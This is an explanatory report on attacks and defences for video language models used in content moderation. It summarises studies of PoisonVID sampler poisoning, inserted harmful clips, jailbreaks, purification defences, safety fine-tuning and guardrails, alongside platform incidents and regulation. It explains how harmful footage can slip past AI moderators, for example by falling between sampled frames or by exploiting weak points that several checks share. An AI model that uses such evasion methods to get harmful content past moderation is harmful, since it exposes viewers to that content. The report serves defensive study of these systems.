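Even 4% may overstate the defences' effect. Every video tested had initially escaped detection, so any processing that changes some answers at random can only raise the detection rate. Zhu and colleagues do not report a comparison with random noise, which would show how much of the recovery comes from the cleaning itself. They also do not report how often the defences caused false alarms on harmless videos.

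These defences perform poorly because of where they act. With omission, the cleaning software never receives the harmful frames. With suppression, it receives them, but they are ordinary pictures with no computed pattern to remove, and the evidence disappears later, inside the model.

To check whether cleaning made harm easier to recognise, Zhu and colleagues used the image-text model SigLIP to measure how closely the frames matched descriptions of harmful content. Cleaning improved the match by at most 1.3%. Most defences weakened it, and VideoPure reduced it by 21% for omission attacks and 29% for suppression attacks, so cleaning can remove evidence of harm as well as noise.

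VideoPure did no better than the image defences, with an average detection rate of 3.4% compared with their 4.2%. It relies on smooth motion from one frame to the next, but 32 frames spread over two minutes are almost four seconds apart. It might work better on the full video before sampling, but that would take much more computation.

Cleaning may still help against attacks on VideoLLMs that DEFTEVAL did not include, such as I2V-MLLM, in which pixel changes make the model misread frames it has received. These attacks are closer to the problem that most of the eleven defences were designed to solve.

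### Why the choice of model mattered more

Zhu and colleagues found that the model explained 25.4% of the variation among the 825 results, the category of harm 9.4%, the attack 7.9% and the defence only 3.1%.

The other 54.2% came from particular combinations of factors and from chance, so the defence can still matter in a specific case. For example, PAD recovered 42% of the corner pictures of pornography with LLaVA-Video-32B, while SuperRes, which sharpens the picture, recovered 5%. But no defence worked well across the models.

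The average detection rate was 8.2% for LLaVA-Video-32B, 7.9% for VideoLLaMA3, 2.4% for LLaVA-Video-7B, 2.0% for ShareGPT4Video and 0.1% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B. The last result fits the insertion study, in which a LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B model answered "no" to every segment and every overlay. Cleaning the frames cannot help much if a model gives the same answer to every input.

Each model was tested only on videos it had already failed on, so these figures do not rank the models by overall safety. A platform choosing a model also needs to know how many harmful videos the model detects in the first place.

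Zhu and colleagues raised detection from 4.8% to 11.0% by removing token compression. In that experiment, they used corner pictures and overlays with two defences, DiffPure and PAD. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Model | Crime | Pornography | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 0.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 6.5 | 6.8 | 0.2 |
| LLaVA-Video-32B | 17.0 | 14.8 | 6.2 |
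| ShareGPT4Video-8B | 0.2 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 4.8 | 28.0 | −4.0 |

Compression is therefore one cause of suppression, but the models still missed 89% of these videos without compression, so much of the loss must happen in the encoder or the language model. Zhu and colleagues overstate this result when they say the test confirms that compression is what discards the evidence.

Keeping the extra detail by skipping 2×2 averaging would also quadruple the token count, from 1,568 to 6,272 for 32 frames with a 14×14 grid. A platform could use the full detail only for a small share of videos, flagged by a screen that needs less compute, but this would not help with videos that the screen missed.

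Zhu and colleagues suggest that the models recovered pornography more often because a single frame can show it clearly, while recognising a crime or a fight may require following events over time. Refusals might also contribute, since the study counts them as detections and models may be especially likely to refuse to discuss pornography.

### Training a model to respond safely

Jailbreaks need a different defence, because the model has often received the harmful content and helps anyway. VideoSafety-R1, which Sun and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, trains a model to assess the video and the question separately before answering.

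The training set has 46,000 examples. In the first stage, the researchers add an "alarm token" to the visual tokens and another to the text tokens. These are vectors whose values the model learns during training. The model uses each one to classify its part of the input as harmful or safe, while also learning to write a suitable answer:

total loss = answer loss + λ₁ × video classification loss + λ₂ × text classification loss

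In the second stage, the model learns to write out its reasoning, label the video and the question, and then answer. Reinforcement learning rewards correct labels, the right format and similarity to a safe reference answer. When both labels are correct, similarity counts for less, so the model can word its answer more freely. The training compares several answers to the same question and favours those that score above the group's average.

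Sun and colleagues tested the method on harmful questions about harmful videos from VideoSafetyEval, and measured wrongful refusals with harmless questions.

| Model | Safe answers, before | Safe answers, after | Harmless questions refused, before | Harmless questions refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA3-2B | 18.4% | 89.5% | 0.7% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.0% | 91.7% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
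| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.3% | 95.4% | 2.8% | 1.0% |

The 2-billion-parameter model made a large gain, but it also refused about one harmless question in eight. It lost little general ability, as its scores on five video tests fell by an average of 0.66 percentage points.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the safety examples, without alarm tokens or reinforcement learning, produced most of the gain on VideoSafetyEval, raising VideoLLaMA3-2B's share of safe answers from 18.4% to 74.0%. The additional steps mattered more for unfamiliar material. On a safety test with still images, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share only from 30% to 37%, while the full method raised it to 89%. The image test is better evidence that the safer behaviour generalises, because the training examples and VideoSafetyEval come from the same pool of videos and questions.

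Training on images can also protect a video model. After training on SPA-VL, an image dataset, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave safe answers 86.9% of the time and refused none of the harmless questions. However, its answers to the harmful questions scored 2.3 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 3.4 for VideoSafety-R1. Self-Reminder, which only prompts the model to behave responsibly, raised the share of safe answers from 57.3% to 65.2%.

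In *SafeVid*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) built about 350,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers from detailed text descriptions of 12,377 videos. Gemini 2.0 Pro used the descriptions to write questions likely to provoke unsafe answers. LLaVA-NeXT-Video supplied poor answers, and GPT-4 wrote better ones that explained the risk and suggested a safe alternative.

The model then learns from the pairs through direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely. For each pair, the loss is

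−log σ(β·(c − r))

Here c is the logarithm of how many times more likely the preferred answer has become since training began, and r is the same measure for the rejected answer. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, which was 0.1, controls how strongly a given change counts in training. The loss falls as c rises above r.

The share of safe answers to ordinary adversarial questions rose from 54% to 96% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video and from 77% to 96% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On questions that people had rewritten to hide their harmful aim, it rose from 46% to 86% and from 60% to 90%, respectively. GPT-4o judged whether the answers were safe.

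The effects on general ability were mixed. LLaVA-NeXT-Video's average perception score rose from 0.98 to 1.11, but its reasoning score fell from 1.14 to 0.99, a relative loss of 13%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 3% on perception and 5% on reasoning. The researchers used a cluster of 160 A800 GPUs, although much of the improvement on the ordinary questions appeared with 10% to 20% of the data.

VideoSafety-R1 and SafeVid both protect models against some attacks. When harmful questions were written into the video frames, VideoLLaMA3-2B answered safely 95.7% of the time after VideoSafety-R1 training, up from 10.6%. SafeVid reduced the success rate of image jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 24% to 4% on an easier set and from 64% to 29% on a harder one. But LLaVA-NeXT-Video still answered safely only 23% of the time on StrongReject, a test of text-only jailbreaks.

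Neither study's main results cover hidden harmful clips, PoisonVID, other computed changes to a video's pixels, or backdoors.

### Using a separate checker

A platform can also run an image model on individual frames before the VideoLLM's sampler discards any. This avoids the main weakness of VLM-Det, which examined only the frames the sampler had already chosen. The insertion study supports this approach, since LLaVA-Video-7B's visual encoder recognised harmful footage that the full model missed.

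The main difficulty is false alarms. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one harmless frame in 1,000, independently for each frame. At one frame per second, it would flag 11% of harmless two-minute videos and 97% of harmless hour-long ones. The real figures would probably be lower because neighbouring frames look alike. The platform could also require several flagged frames close together before it flags a video. An image filter may also misjudge events that can be understood only across several frames.

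An alternative is to examine the video as a whole with a guardrail, a model trained to check content against a safety policy rather than to answer general questions. *SafeWatch* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) describes an 8-billion-parameter guardrail that outputs which policies a video violates and why.

SafeWatch uses a small network to divide the video into events that might contain unsafe behaviour, then takes one frame from each. It processes the policies separately, because language models tend to give more weight to later ones in a long prompt. For each policy, it keeps only the most relevant visual tokens. Chen and colleagues report that it improves on earlier guardrails by 28.2% on their own benchmark and 13.6% on existing ones, with 10% less computation on average.

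SafeWatch's sampling by event could help with a spliced clip, because the cuts at either end may mark the clip as a separate event. But SafeWatch uses neural networks to choose what to keep, and an attacker might fool them. It also discards visual tokens, which could remove a small picture in the corner of the frame. SafeWatch appeared in December 2024, before the insertion study and PoisonVID, so its original evaluation could not include either.

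*SafeLens* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) reduces computation by doing less work on videos that are easier to classify. It samples at most one frame per second. A small classifier uses the model's internal state to estimate the probability of each kind of violation, while another model captions the frames. If the classifier's confidence is too low, a slower stage reasons through the captions, the probabilities and the policy before deciding.

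SafeWatch's training dataset has 2 million videos, most of them labelled by AI models without human review. Nahin and colleagues found several wrong labels in a random check, so they filtered the 6.5% of the data that is public, keeping 48,000 examples that seemed to improve the model's judgements on a validation set.

SafeLens reportedly outperformed SafeWatch, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro while using less compute. The researchers used SafeWatch's real-world test videos as the validation set and held back its AI-generated videos, so the results on the AI-generated videos are more independent evidence.

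As with any cascade, if an uploader gets a harmful video past the fast classifier, the slower stage never checks it. There appears to be no published test of SafeLens or SafeWatch against PoisonVID, the three insertion methods, computed pixel changes or backdoors.

Other guardrails add reasoning and accept more kinds of input. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) covers text, images, video and sound, which could help when the evidence is in the speech. *Controllable Multi-label Video Safety Detection via Adaptive Tversky Policy Optimization* (October 2026) still uses SafeWatch as a specialised baseline. High scores on ordinary harmful videos do not show how any of these guardrails would perform against an uploader trying to evade them.

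## How much of this would succeed on a real platform?

PoisonVID and other attacks that rely on small pixel changes would probably succeed less often on a real platform than in the laboratory, because platforms re-encode uploads and check them in several ways. Re-encoding has much less effect on harmful footage that an uploader splices in without computed pixel changes. It is unknown how often either kind of video would get past a platform, because the experiments measured a model's answers, not the decisions of a complete moderation system.

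### What a platform adds

Platforms use different checks, but a large one can combine several. The table lists the main checks and whether Cao and colleagues included each one when they tested PoisonVID.

| Layer | How it could stop a hidden clip | In the PoisonVID tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding | Damages computed pixel changes | Yes, with one sampler |
| Matching against known files | Recognises footage the platform has already banned | No |
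| Video language model | Reports what the sampled frames show | Yes |
| Audio and text checks | Find clues in speech, titles and on-screen text | No |
| Account signals | Bring extra scrutiny to suspicious or previously penalised accounts | No |
| User reports | Alert the platform after viewers have seen the clip | No |
| Human review | Lets a person watch the footage and decide | No |

File matching relies on fingerprints, short codes that software computes from a video. The platform stores the fingerprints of banned footage and compares each upload with them. Some fingerprints change completely if anyone alters the file, while others stay similar after small edits. Neither kind can match footage that the platform has not already fingerprinted. Cao and colleagues took their harmful clips from public datasets and websites, so a platform might already have had some of them on file. But a four-second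 extract inside a longer video is harder to match than a complete copy.

Laboratory results mostly overstate the attacker's chances because the tests leave out these layers. But a real uploader can see whether a video stays up and try again with a different version, whereas PoisonVID's attacker never receives any response from the target. Account signals limit these retries only if the platform penalises repeated violations and recognises when the same person opens a new account.

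### What re-encoding does to PoisonVID

Platforms convert uploads into standard formats and usually make copies at several resolutions. To imitate this, Cao and colleagues processed PoisonVID videos in four ways and retested them with the AKS sampler. H.264 and H.265 are common compression standards. With either, a higher CRF setting compresses the video more and removes more detail.

| Processing | Attack success | Harmful frames selected, out of 4 | Relevance score of harmful frames |
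|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 0.72 | 0.0002 |
| H.264, CRF 28 | 83% | 1.22 | 0.018 |
| H.265, CRF 28 | 82% | 1.28 | 0.049 |
| H.264, CRF 32 | 77% | 1.52 | 0.061 |
| Reduction to 360p | 46% | 1.85 | 0.482 |

A small recovery in the relevance score can have a large effect, because the sampler ranks frames instead of requiring a minimum score. A score of 0.018 is still far below the harmful frame's original score, but the frame will displace an ordinary one that scores 0.01.

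Reducing the resolution weakens the attack most because it averages neighbouring pixels. Shrinking a picture from 1,080 lines to 360 turns each block of nine pixels into one. If an attacker randomly raises or lowers each of the nine by 8 colour steps, the changes partly cancel, and their average is typically only about 8/√9, or 2.7 steps. PoisonVID's pattern is not random, so it may lose more or less than this, but it also depends on fine differences between pixels.

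A visible insertion doesn't depend on such differences. Neighbouring pixels in a picture of a person mostly have similar colours, so their average still looks like the person. A corner picture covers 4% of the frame at any resolution, although at 360p it is only 128×72 pixels and loses some detail. Re-encoding also doesn't change the timing, so a four-second segment that fell between two sampled frames still falls between them.

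The pixel changes may account for little of the 46% success rate at 360p. When the clips had no pixel changes, the six models failed on 21% to 39% of videos under AKS. In the separate selection test described earlier, AKS chose 1.69 harmful frames on average from unaltered clips, slightly fewer than the 1.85 it chose from PoisonVID clips at 360p. The comparison is rough because the samples may differ, but it suggests that the pixel changes had largely stopped affecting the sampler at that resolution.

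Cao and colleagues conclude the opposite, that most of the ranking remains poisoned even at 360p. The relevance score of 0.482 supports this, as it is well below the 0.81 to 0.99 they measured before the attack. But they did not report results for unaltered clips at 360p, which would show how much of the failure comes from the attack and how much from the sampler, the model or the lower picture quality.

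A platform could run its sampler on a low-resolution copy of each video, which it probably produces anyway. This would weaken PoisonVID with little extra work, but it would also make small text harder to read. An attacker could respond by computing pixel changes that survive a range of compression settings and resolutions. Cao and colleagues suggested this but did not test it.

### How misses combine

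If a platform's layers failed independently, the share of harmful videos that got past all of them would be the product of their miss rates:

m₁ × m₂ × m₃ × …

Two checks that each miss 20% would together miss 4%. The calculation is too optimistic if the same videos defeat both checks.

Two automated checks can let more harmful videos through when they sample the same frames, even if each check is as accurate as before. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 harmful videos face two checks that each miss 200. If the checks fail independently, 40 videos get past both. If both checks instead sample the same frames, and the harmful clip falls between those frames in 100 of the videos, both miss all 100. Each also misses 100 of the remaining 900, or one in nine. If those other failures are independent, about 11 more videos get past both (900 × 1/9 × 1/9), for a total of 111, nearly three times as many.

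In general, if a share s of the videos defeats both checks for the same reason, and the checks miss shares a and b of the rest independently, the combined miss rate is

s + (1 − s)·a·b

For ordinary uploads, s may be small, but an uploader who knows about the shared weakness can make every video exploit it, which brings s close to 1. The second check then adds almost no protection against that uploader, however well it performs on average.

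Moderation systems do share components in this way. Several parts of ByteDance's system reuse UNIVID's caption, so an event missing from the caption is missing from all of them unless another signal reveals it. Similarly, a harm detector that examined only the sampled frames helped little against PoisonVID. Cao and colleagues recommend that a platform's harm filter and relevance scorer use different underlying models. They also recommend logging relevance scores, because a sudden drop in the scores for a few seconds of video could reveal an attack afterwards.

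Viewers are a more independent check because they watch the video continuously. If viewers and reviewers caught 70% of the 111 videos in the example, about 33 would remain. But user reports arrive only after people have seen the footage, and they help only if the platform acts on them.

### A livestream that TikTok's AI flagged

On 4 August 2026, a livestream showing self-harm stayed on TikTok for about 15 minutes. LBC's *TikTok whistleblower warns AI moderation risks a 'generation’s mental health'* reports that viewers flagged it thousands of times. A TikTok spokesperson said that the company's AI moderation system had also flagged it within minutes and sent it to a human reviewer, but that the reviewer got an error message when trying to take it down.

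Sinkewicz (2026), writing for Fox Business, describes the error differently, saying TikTok blamed a "moderator error", which sounds like a person's mistake rather than a software fault. Brohi (2026), writing for ARY News, reports that the broadcast ran for at least 30 minutes but was available for roughly half that time, which would fit LBC's figure. TikTok told reporters that it had contacted law enforcement and ended later streams from the same account within 90 seconds.

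According to TikTok, its AI detected the stream, but there was a delay before it was removed. If so, the moderation process failed, rather than a model being attacked, and a better video language model would not have fixed the problem. LBC refers only to an AI moderation system, which could have been a classifier or a language model, so the case is not evidence about how well VideoLLMs detect such footage.

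The copies are harder to explain. Three weeks later, hundreds of versions were still circulating on TikTok, according to LBC. Lynda Ouazar, a former TikTok moderator, reported one on 19 August, and an hour later TikTok told her that it had reviewed the video and found no violations. By then the footage was widely known, and file matching is meant to catch known footage.

Ouazar's rejected report shows that user reports are a weak safeguard if the platform repeats its original error when it reviews them. One case is not enough to tell how often TikTok makes such mistakes. It is also unclear from LBC's account whether the uploaders had edited the copies enough to escape matching, or whether a person or an AI rejected the report.

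### Fewer human reviewers

TikTok has been cutting the staff who would handle such cases. LBC reports that the company cut 400 moderator jobs in London in December 2025 and later 300 trust and safety jobs in Ireland, and that it plans to close its Nashville office, which has 250 moderators.

Ouazar was among those who lost their jobs in London. She had helped train TikTok's AI by comparing its decisions with those of human teams, and she says the AI improved slowly and was never ready to replace them. She says it could not tell, for example, whether someone was holding a knife to cook or to commit a crime. Her account may not describe the current system, because her experience ended in 2025. She is also taking legal action against TikTok over alleged bullying and union busting.

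TikTok disputes her view of the technology. Ali Law, its director of public policy for Northern Europe, said newer models can use context to distinguish a knife in a cooking video from one in a violent encounter. He added that TikTok makes such changes gradually, with human oversight. The chair of the UK Parliament's science and technology committee accused the company of failing to provide evidence that the cuts made moderation more effective.

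It is unclear whether the cuts contributed to the delay in August. Brohi reports that the stream went to TikTok's American moderation team, while most of the job losses were in London and Ireland. Martha Dark, co-founder of the campaign group Foxglove, criticised TikTok for crediting its AI with successes but blaming an individual moderator for this failure.

TikTok's main evidence for automation is the share of removals that need no human. Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026 and says automated technology removed over 97% of them. The remaining 3% would be up to about 5.6 million videos, or some 62,000 a day. These may include many of the hardest cases, because automated systems are more likely to remove easy violations.

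The 97% figure also leaves out harmful videos that nobody removed. If an attack made a model miss a million more videos and users reported none of them, the figure would not change.

Meta also has fewer human reviewers as it moves to language models. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises the *Guardian*’s interviews with Meta employees. Some teams have only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and employees say the AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. They also say users now find it harder to get wrong decisions corrected. Meta denies that its moderation is dysfunctional and says users can appeal.

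### How people already evade moderation

Uploaders have simpler ways to evade moderation than computing pixel changes. ByteDance and Hello Group evidently encounter tricks such as split-screen video and hidden contact details often enough to train their models against them.

Uploaders can also disguise what a video means. CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that works against online antisemitism, describes an AI-generated Instagram video that celebrated the Holocaust. Its on-screen text used a juice-box emoji to refer to Jews, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A model could recognise the emoji and still miss this meaning. Re-encoding the video or giving the model more frames would not help. CyberWell also warns that people add humour or disclaimers to make hateful posts look acceptable, and that part of the evidence may be in a username, a comment or the sound.

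None of these examples shows that the uploader was targeting a language model, because the same tricks can work against a classifier, a keyword filter or a hurried reviewer. But as platforms replace their classifiers with language models, anyone who keeps changing a video until it stays up will be testing a language model, even if they don't know it.

A successful PoisonVID upload would also be hard to recognise, because it would look like an ordinary miss unless staff kept the original file and examined its pixels or relevance scores. The number of known attacks is therefore a poor guide to how many have occurred.

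### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report on their automated moderation, but its reporting rules do not set a minimum accuracy. Under Article 15, in the final text that the Council of the EU published before the Act was signed, a service must report how and why it uses automated moderation, "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", and any safeguards. Small companies are exempt unless they run one of the very large platforms that the EU has designated.

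Three other provisions affect individual decisions:

- Under Article 16, if a platform uses automation to handle a report of illegal content, it must tell the person who made the report.
- Under Article 17, it must give affected uploaders a reason for removing or restricting their content and tell them, where applicable, that it used automation.
- Under Article 20, qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, so the platform cannot leave them entirely to software.

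Article 20 also covers people whose reports the platform has rejected. A user in the EU in Ouazar's position could therefore complain, and the platform would need more than a second automated check to satisfy the Act. The explanation required by Article 17 helps an honest uploader appeal, but an attacker can also learn something from it about what the system detected.

The largest platforms must publish transparency reports twice a year and other services once a year, according to the European Commission's *Commission harmonises transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act*. The Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* introduced common templates for these reports. It required platforms to start collecting data in the new format on 1 July 2025, with the first reports due in early 2026.

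Common templates do not settle what "accuracy" should mean. Wei, Zufall and Jia point out in *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* that the usual definition, the share of correct decisions, works badly when violations are rare. If 1% of uploads break the rules, a model that approves everything is 99% accurate. The Act also doesn't specify which videos a platform should test or who should decide the correct answers. Wei and colleagues conclude that a platform could meet the Act's requirement with a deficient report.

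DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* adds that counting an automated system's actions cannot reveal its mistakes, because the system treats every decision as correct. People have to check a sample of those decisions, and the sample must include approved videos to estimate missed violations. But a random sample of ordinary uploads would probably contain few or no deliberate attacks, so a platform could accurately report a low error rate and still be vulnerable to PoisonVID.

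The EU AI Act deals with attacks more directly. Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate protection against data poisoning and against inputs designed to cause mistakes. However, the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include content moderation by online platforms, so Article 15 does not appear to cover a typical moderation model.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering the most serious illegal material, and to remove illegal content swiftly once they know about it. The Act itself sets no minimum accuracy for moderation models, though it leaves much of the detail to codes of practice from Ofcom, the regulator. A successful attack on a platform's model would therefore not be a breach in itself, although the platform could breach its duties by leaving harmful videos online.

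### The Oversight Board's review

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, is preparing guidance for the whole industry on language models. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on 1 October, announces the research and asks for public comments. The Board expects benefits such as fewer wrongful removals, better explanations and less distressing work for human reviewers. It also names risks, including bias, invented details, and difficulty with sarcasm and coded language.

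The Board asks for evidence on video, on when a system should pass a case to a person, and on how to test and audit these models. It does not mention deliberate attacks, although the question about testing could cover them. CyberWell's examples come from its response to this request.

The Board has had early access to Meta's new enforcement system. Outside researchers have not, and because the Board's access is confidential, they will depend on what it chooses, or is able, to publish. The Board has also called for independent oversight of the transition and enough data to judge how well the system performs.

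## How far does safety research lag behind capability research?

Safety research on video language models trails capability research, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. The first known attack appeared about ten months after the first models, and benchmarks of whether models answer safely appeared after two years. Most attack studies use models much weaker than the strongest available. Google doesn't list video separately in the safety results it publishes for its recent Gemini models.

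Many papers assert a gap without measuring it. Zhu and colleagues, for example, write that research has largely concentrated on capability and paid less attention to security. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence in *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding*, where they compare their benchmark, Trust-videoLLMs, with ten others for video models. Eight of the ten test truthfulness, two test safety, and none tests fairness or robustness to disturbed inputs. They chose the ten to show why their benchmark was needed, so the list may not be representative.

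### How long did safety research take?

VideoChat and Video-ChatGPT, two of the first widely used open models, appeared in May and June 2023. By November, researchers had tested eight open models on Video-Bench, a capability benchmark.

| Milestone | Date | Months after VideoChat |
|---|---|---|
| Video-Bench | November 2023 | 6 |
| FMM-Attack, the first known attack | March 2024 | 10 |
| SafeWatch, a guardrail with its own benchmark | December 2024 | 19 |
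| SafeVid and Video-SafetyBench | May 2025 | 24 |
| DEFTEVAL | September 2026 | 40 |

Attacks came quickly, partly because Li and colleagues could build on earlier attacks on image classifiers and image-language models. Benchmarks that test whether a general model answers safely came 18 months after Video-Bench. The SafeWatch benchmark came earlier, but it tests whether a guardrail can classify a video.

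Defences against jailbreaks appeared alongside the benchmarks, since SafeVid included a training method. Defences against hidden footage are further behind. Cao and colleagues described the problem in 2025, and Zhu and colleagues say nobody had explicitly designed a defence for it by the time of DEFTEVAL.

Safety research on video also lags behind safety research on still images. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) lists seven earlier surveys, all from 2024, on the safety of models that take images and text. Several surveys of image safety therefore existed before the first benchmark of safe answers for video.

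### Have researchers tested the strongest models?

Wizwand's *Video Reasoning on MMMU Video*, a collection of published benchmark scores, allows a rough comparison between leading models and some of those tested in safety research, as of November 2025. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode scored 84.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.6% and the largest Qwen3-VL model 80%. Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the newest models in the PoisonVID experiments, scored 65.3%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two of the commercial models in Trust-videoLLMs, scored 61.2% and 53.9%. Developers have released several newer models since then, so the gap may now be larger.

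A few studies cover stronger models. CAVALRY-V transferred to Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 Mini. *Distributed Implicit Harm* tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 but did not attack the pixels or the sampler.

Limited access explains part of the gap. The PoisonVID tests would require replacing Gemini's sampler, which outsiders cannot do. The original insertion study needed no such access, so outsiders could repeat it on Gemini.

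Developers also release new versions faster than researchers publish papers, so a study that takes a year will usually describe a model that its developer has already replaced. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index dates the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 19 May 2026, and the cards for versions 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 had appeared by 2 September.

The strongest general models are not always the right comparison. According to Tom's Guide's *Gemini 3.8 Flash has one major advantage over GPT-6 Astra*, Gemini 3.8 Flash accepts video files, while GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 do not. Researchers can still give those two models selected frames as images, but the result then depends on how they choose the frames.

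### What does Trust-videoLLMs measure?

Trust-videoLLMs is one of the broadest tests of these models. Wang and colleagues ran 30 tasks covering five dimensions on 23 models (5 commercial and 18 open). They used 6,955 videos and at most 64 frames per video.

| Dimension | What the tasks test | Example result |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Describing videos, following the order of events, avoiding invented details | Accuracy on questions about time ranged from 1% to 68% |
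| Robustness | Noise, missing or reordered frames, computed pixel changes, misleading text | The Gemini 1.5 models lost no accuracy when frames were missing or out of order |
| Safety | Harmful answers, unsafe footage, deepfakes, jailbreaks | The best model identified deepfakes with 55% accuracy, where guessing would give 50% |
| Fairness | Stereotypes about gender, age, skin colour and occupation | Between 18% and 74% of answers contained stereotypes |
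| Privacy | Recognising private information and declining to reveal it | Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for celebrities' private details |

Claude Sonnet 4 ranked first overall, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The best open model, InternVL2.5-78B, came fifth, ahead of GPT-4o.

In one safety task, models had to identify and describe subtle unsafe content or behaviour in 50 YouTube videos. DeepSeek, a language model, judged the answers. Oryx-34B, an open model, succeeded on 52% of the videos, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 16%. GPT-4o succeeded on 8%, and several open models succeeded on none.

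With 50 videos, the standard error on Oryx-34B's result is about 7 percentage points, so its lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model is better at reasoning across time and different kinds of input, but they didn't test this. Every video contained something risky, so the task could not measure whether Oryx-34B also raises more false alarms. Oryx1.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, scored 2%.

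A second task comes close to repeating the insertion study on commercial models. The researchers replaced 10% to 20% of each of 100 harmless videos with pornography, violence or hate speech. But instead of counting how often a model reported the inserted footage, they averaged three figures:

score = (refusal rate + low-toxicity score + harmlessness score) / 3

A model that overlooked the footage and politely described the rest could get full marks on the last two and score about 67% overall. Oryx1.5-7B scored 68% while refusing only 6% of the time, and GPT-4o scored 73% while refusing 23% of the time. The task is therefore a poor measure of how often models miss such clips.

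Claude Sonnet 4 refused 92% of the time, which suggests that it detected most of them. However, the researchers identified refusals by matching keywords, including ordinary words such as "public" and "unknown", so they may have counted some normal descriptions as refusals. *VMDT* (2025), a benchmark that includes tests of video generators, avoids part of this problem by reporting the rates of refusals and harmful output separately.

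### Did size or capability predict safety?

Larger models were not consistently safer. Wang and colleagues combined the safety tasks into three scores, where higher is better.

| Model | Avoiding harmful answers | Recognising unsafe content | Resisting manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.2 | 61.7 | 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.5 | 56.3 | 69.6 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 53.7 | 54.3 | 55.0 |
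| LLaVA-Video-72B | 55.5 | 54.3 | 64.1 |

Increasing model size helped more with stereotypes. The share of answers containing stereotypes fell from 70.5% in the smaller Qwen model to 30.7% in the larger one, and from 43.7% to 20% between the two LLaVA-Video models.

Capability was also a poor guide to safety. The benchmark has two rankings for truthfulness, its closest measure of capability, and three for safety. The six rank correlations between them, calculated from the published table, are all between 0.1 and 0.3, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. LLaVA-Video-72B, for instance, ranked fourth and third for truthfulness but 21st for avoiding harmful answers. A high score on a video-reasoning test is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, and the untested models at the top of such tests could be safer or less safe than those in attack studies.

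The paper's results on individual tasks are more reliable than its combined safety scores and the rankings built from them, because several of those scores do not follow from the paper's own formulas. The score for resisting manipulation should give half its weight to deepfake detection, but for most models the published figures closely match the jailbreak results alone. The score for recognising unsafe content should be the average of the 50-video task and the inserted-footage task. That would give Oryx-34B about 60 and Claude Sonnet 4 about 53, but the paper gives them 67.3 and 85.2. Oryx-34B would then rank first in this category, but the published ranking puts it fifth and Claude Sonnet 4 first.

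### Do developers publish safety results for video?

Google describes Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash as accepting text, images, audio and video. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) give safety results only for text, multiple languages and images. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* uses the same three measures. The table shows the change from the previous model in percentage points, where a positive number means safety got worse.

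| Safety measure | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | −10.4 | +0.10 | −0.4 |
| Multiple languages | +0.2 | +0.11 | +5.4 |
| Images | +3.1 | −0.33 | 0.0 |

Even for text and images, these figures give the change in the rate of unsafe answers but not the rate itself. A rise of 5.4 points could be from 1% to 6.4% or from 20% to 25.4%. Google also warns that it has changed its evaluations, so readers cannot add up the changes from one card to the next. It says its staff checked the flagged answers and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious.

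Google may have tested video despite the missing row. Specialist teams outside the development group try to make each model misbehave and may well use video, but the two cards do not break down the teams' findings by type of input. Google has also published a card for the newer Gemini 4 Argon, which may report more.

This evidence concerns one developer. OpenAI and Anthropic have less reason to publish a separate video result because their flagship models do not accept video files. Such a result matters more for companies like Alibaba, whose open Qwen models accept video directly and can be built into other developers' products.

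### How much carries over from image research?

Some image research applies directly to video. In Trust-videoLLMs, Wang and colleagues turned two jailbreaks designed for still images into videos and compared them with two designed for video, VideoJail and VideoJail-Pro. Across the 22 models with published results, safety scores averaged 71 and 74 under the image attacks and 57 and 61 under the video attacks. Claude Sonnet 4 scored at least 84 under three of the attacks but only 51 under VideoJail-Pro. Tests borrowed from image research would have missed that weakness. But the video attacks may be better designed, so the difference does not show that video itself makes jailbreaks easier.

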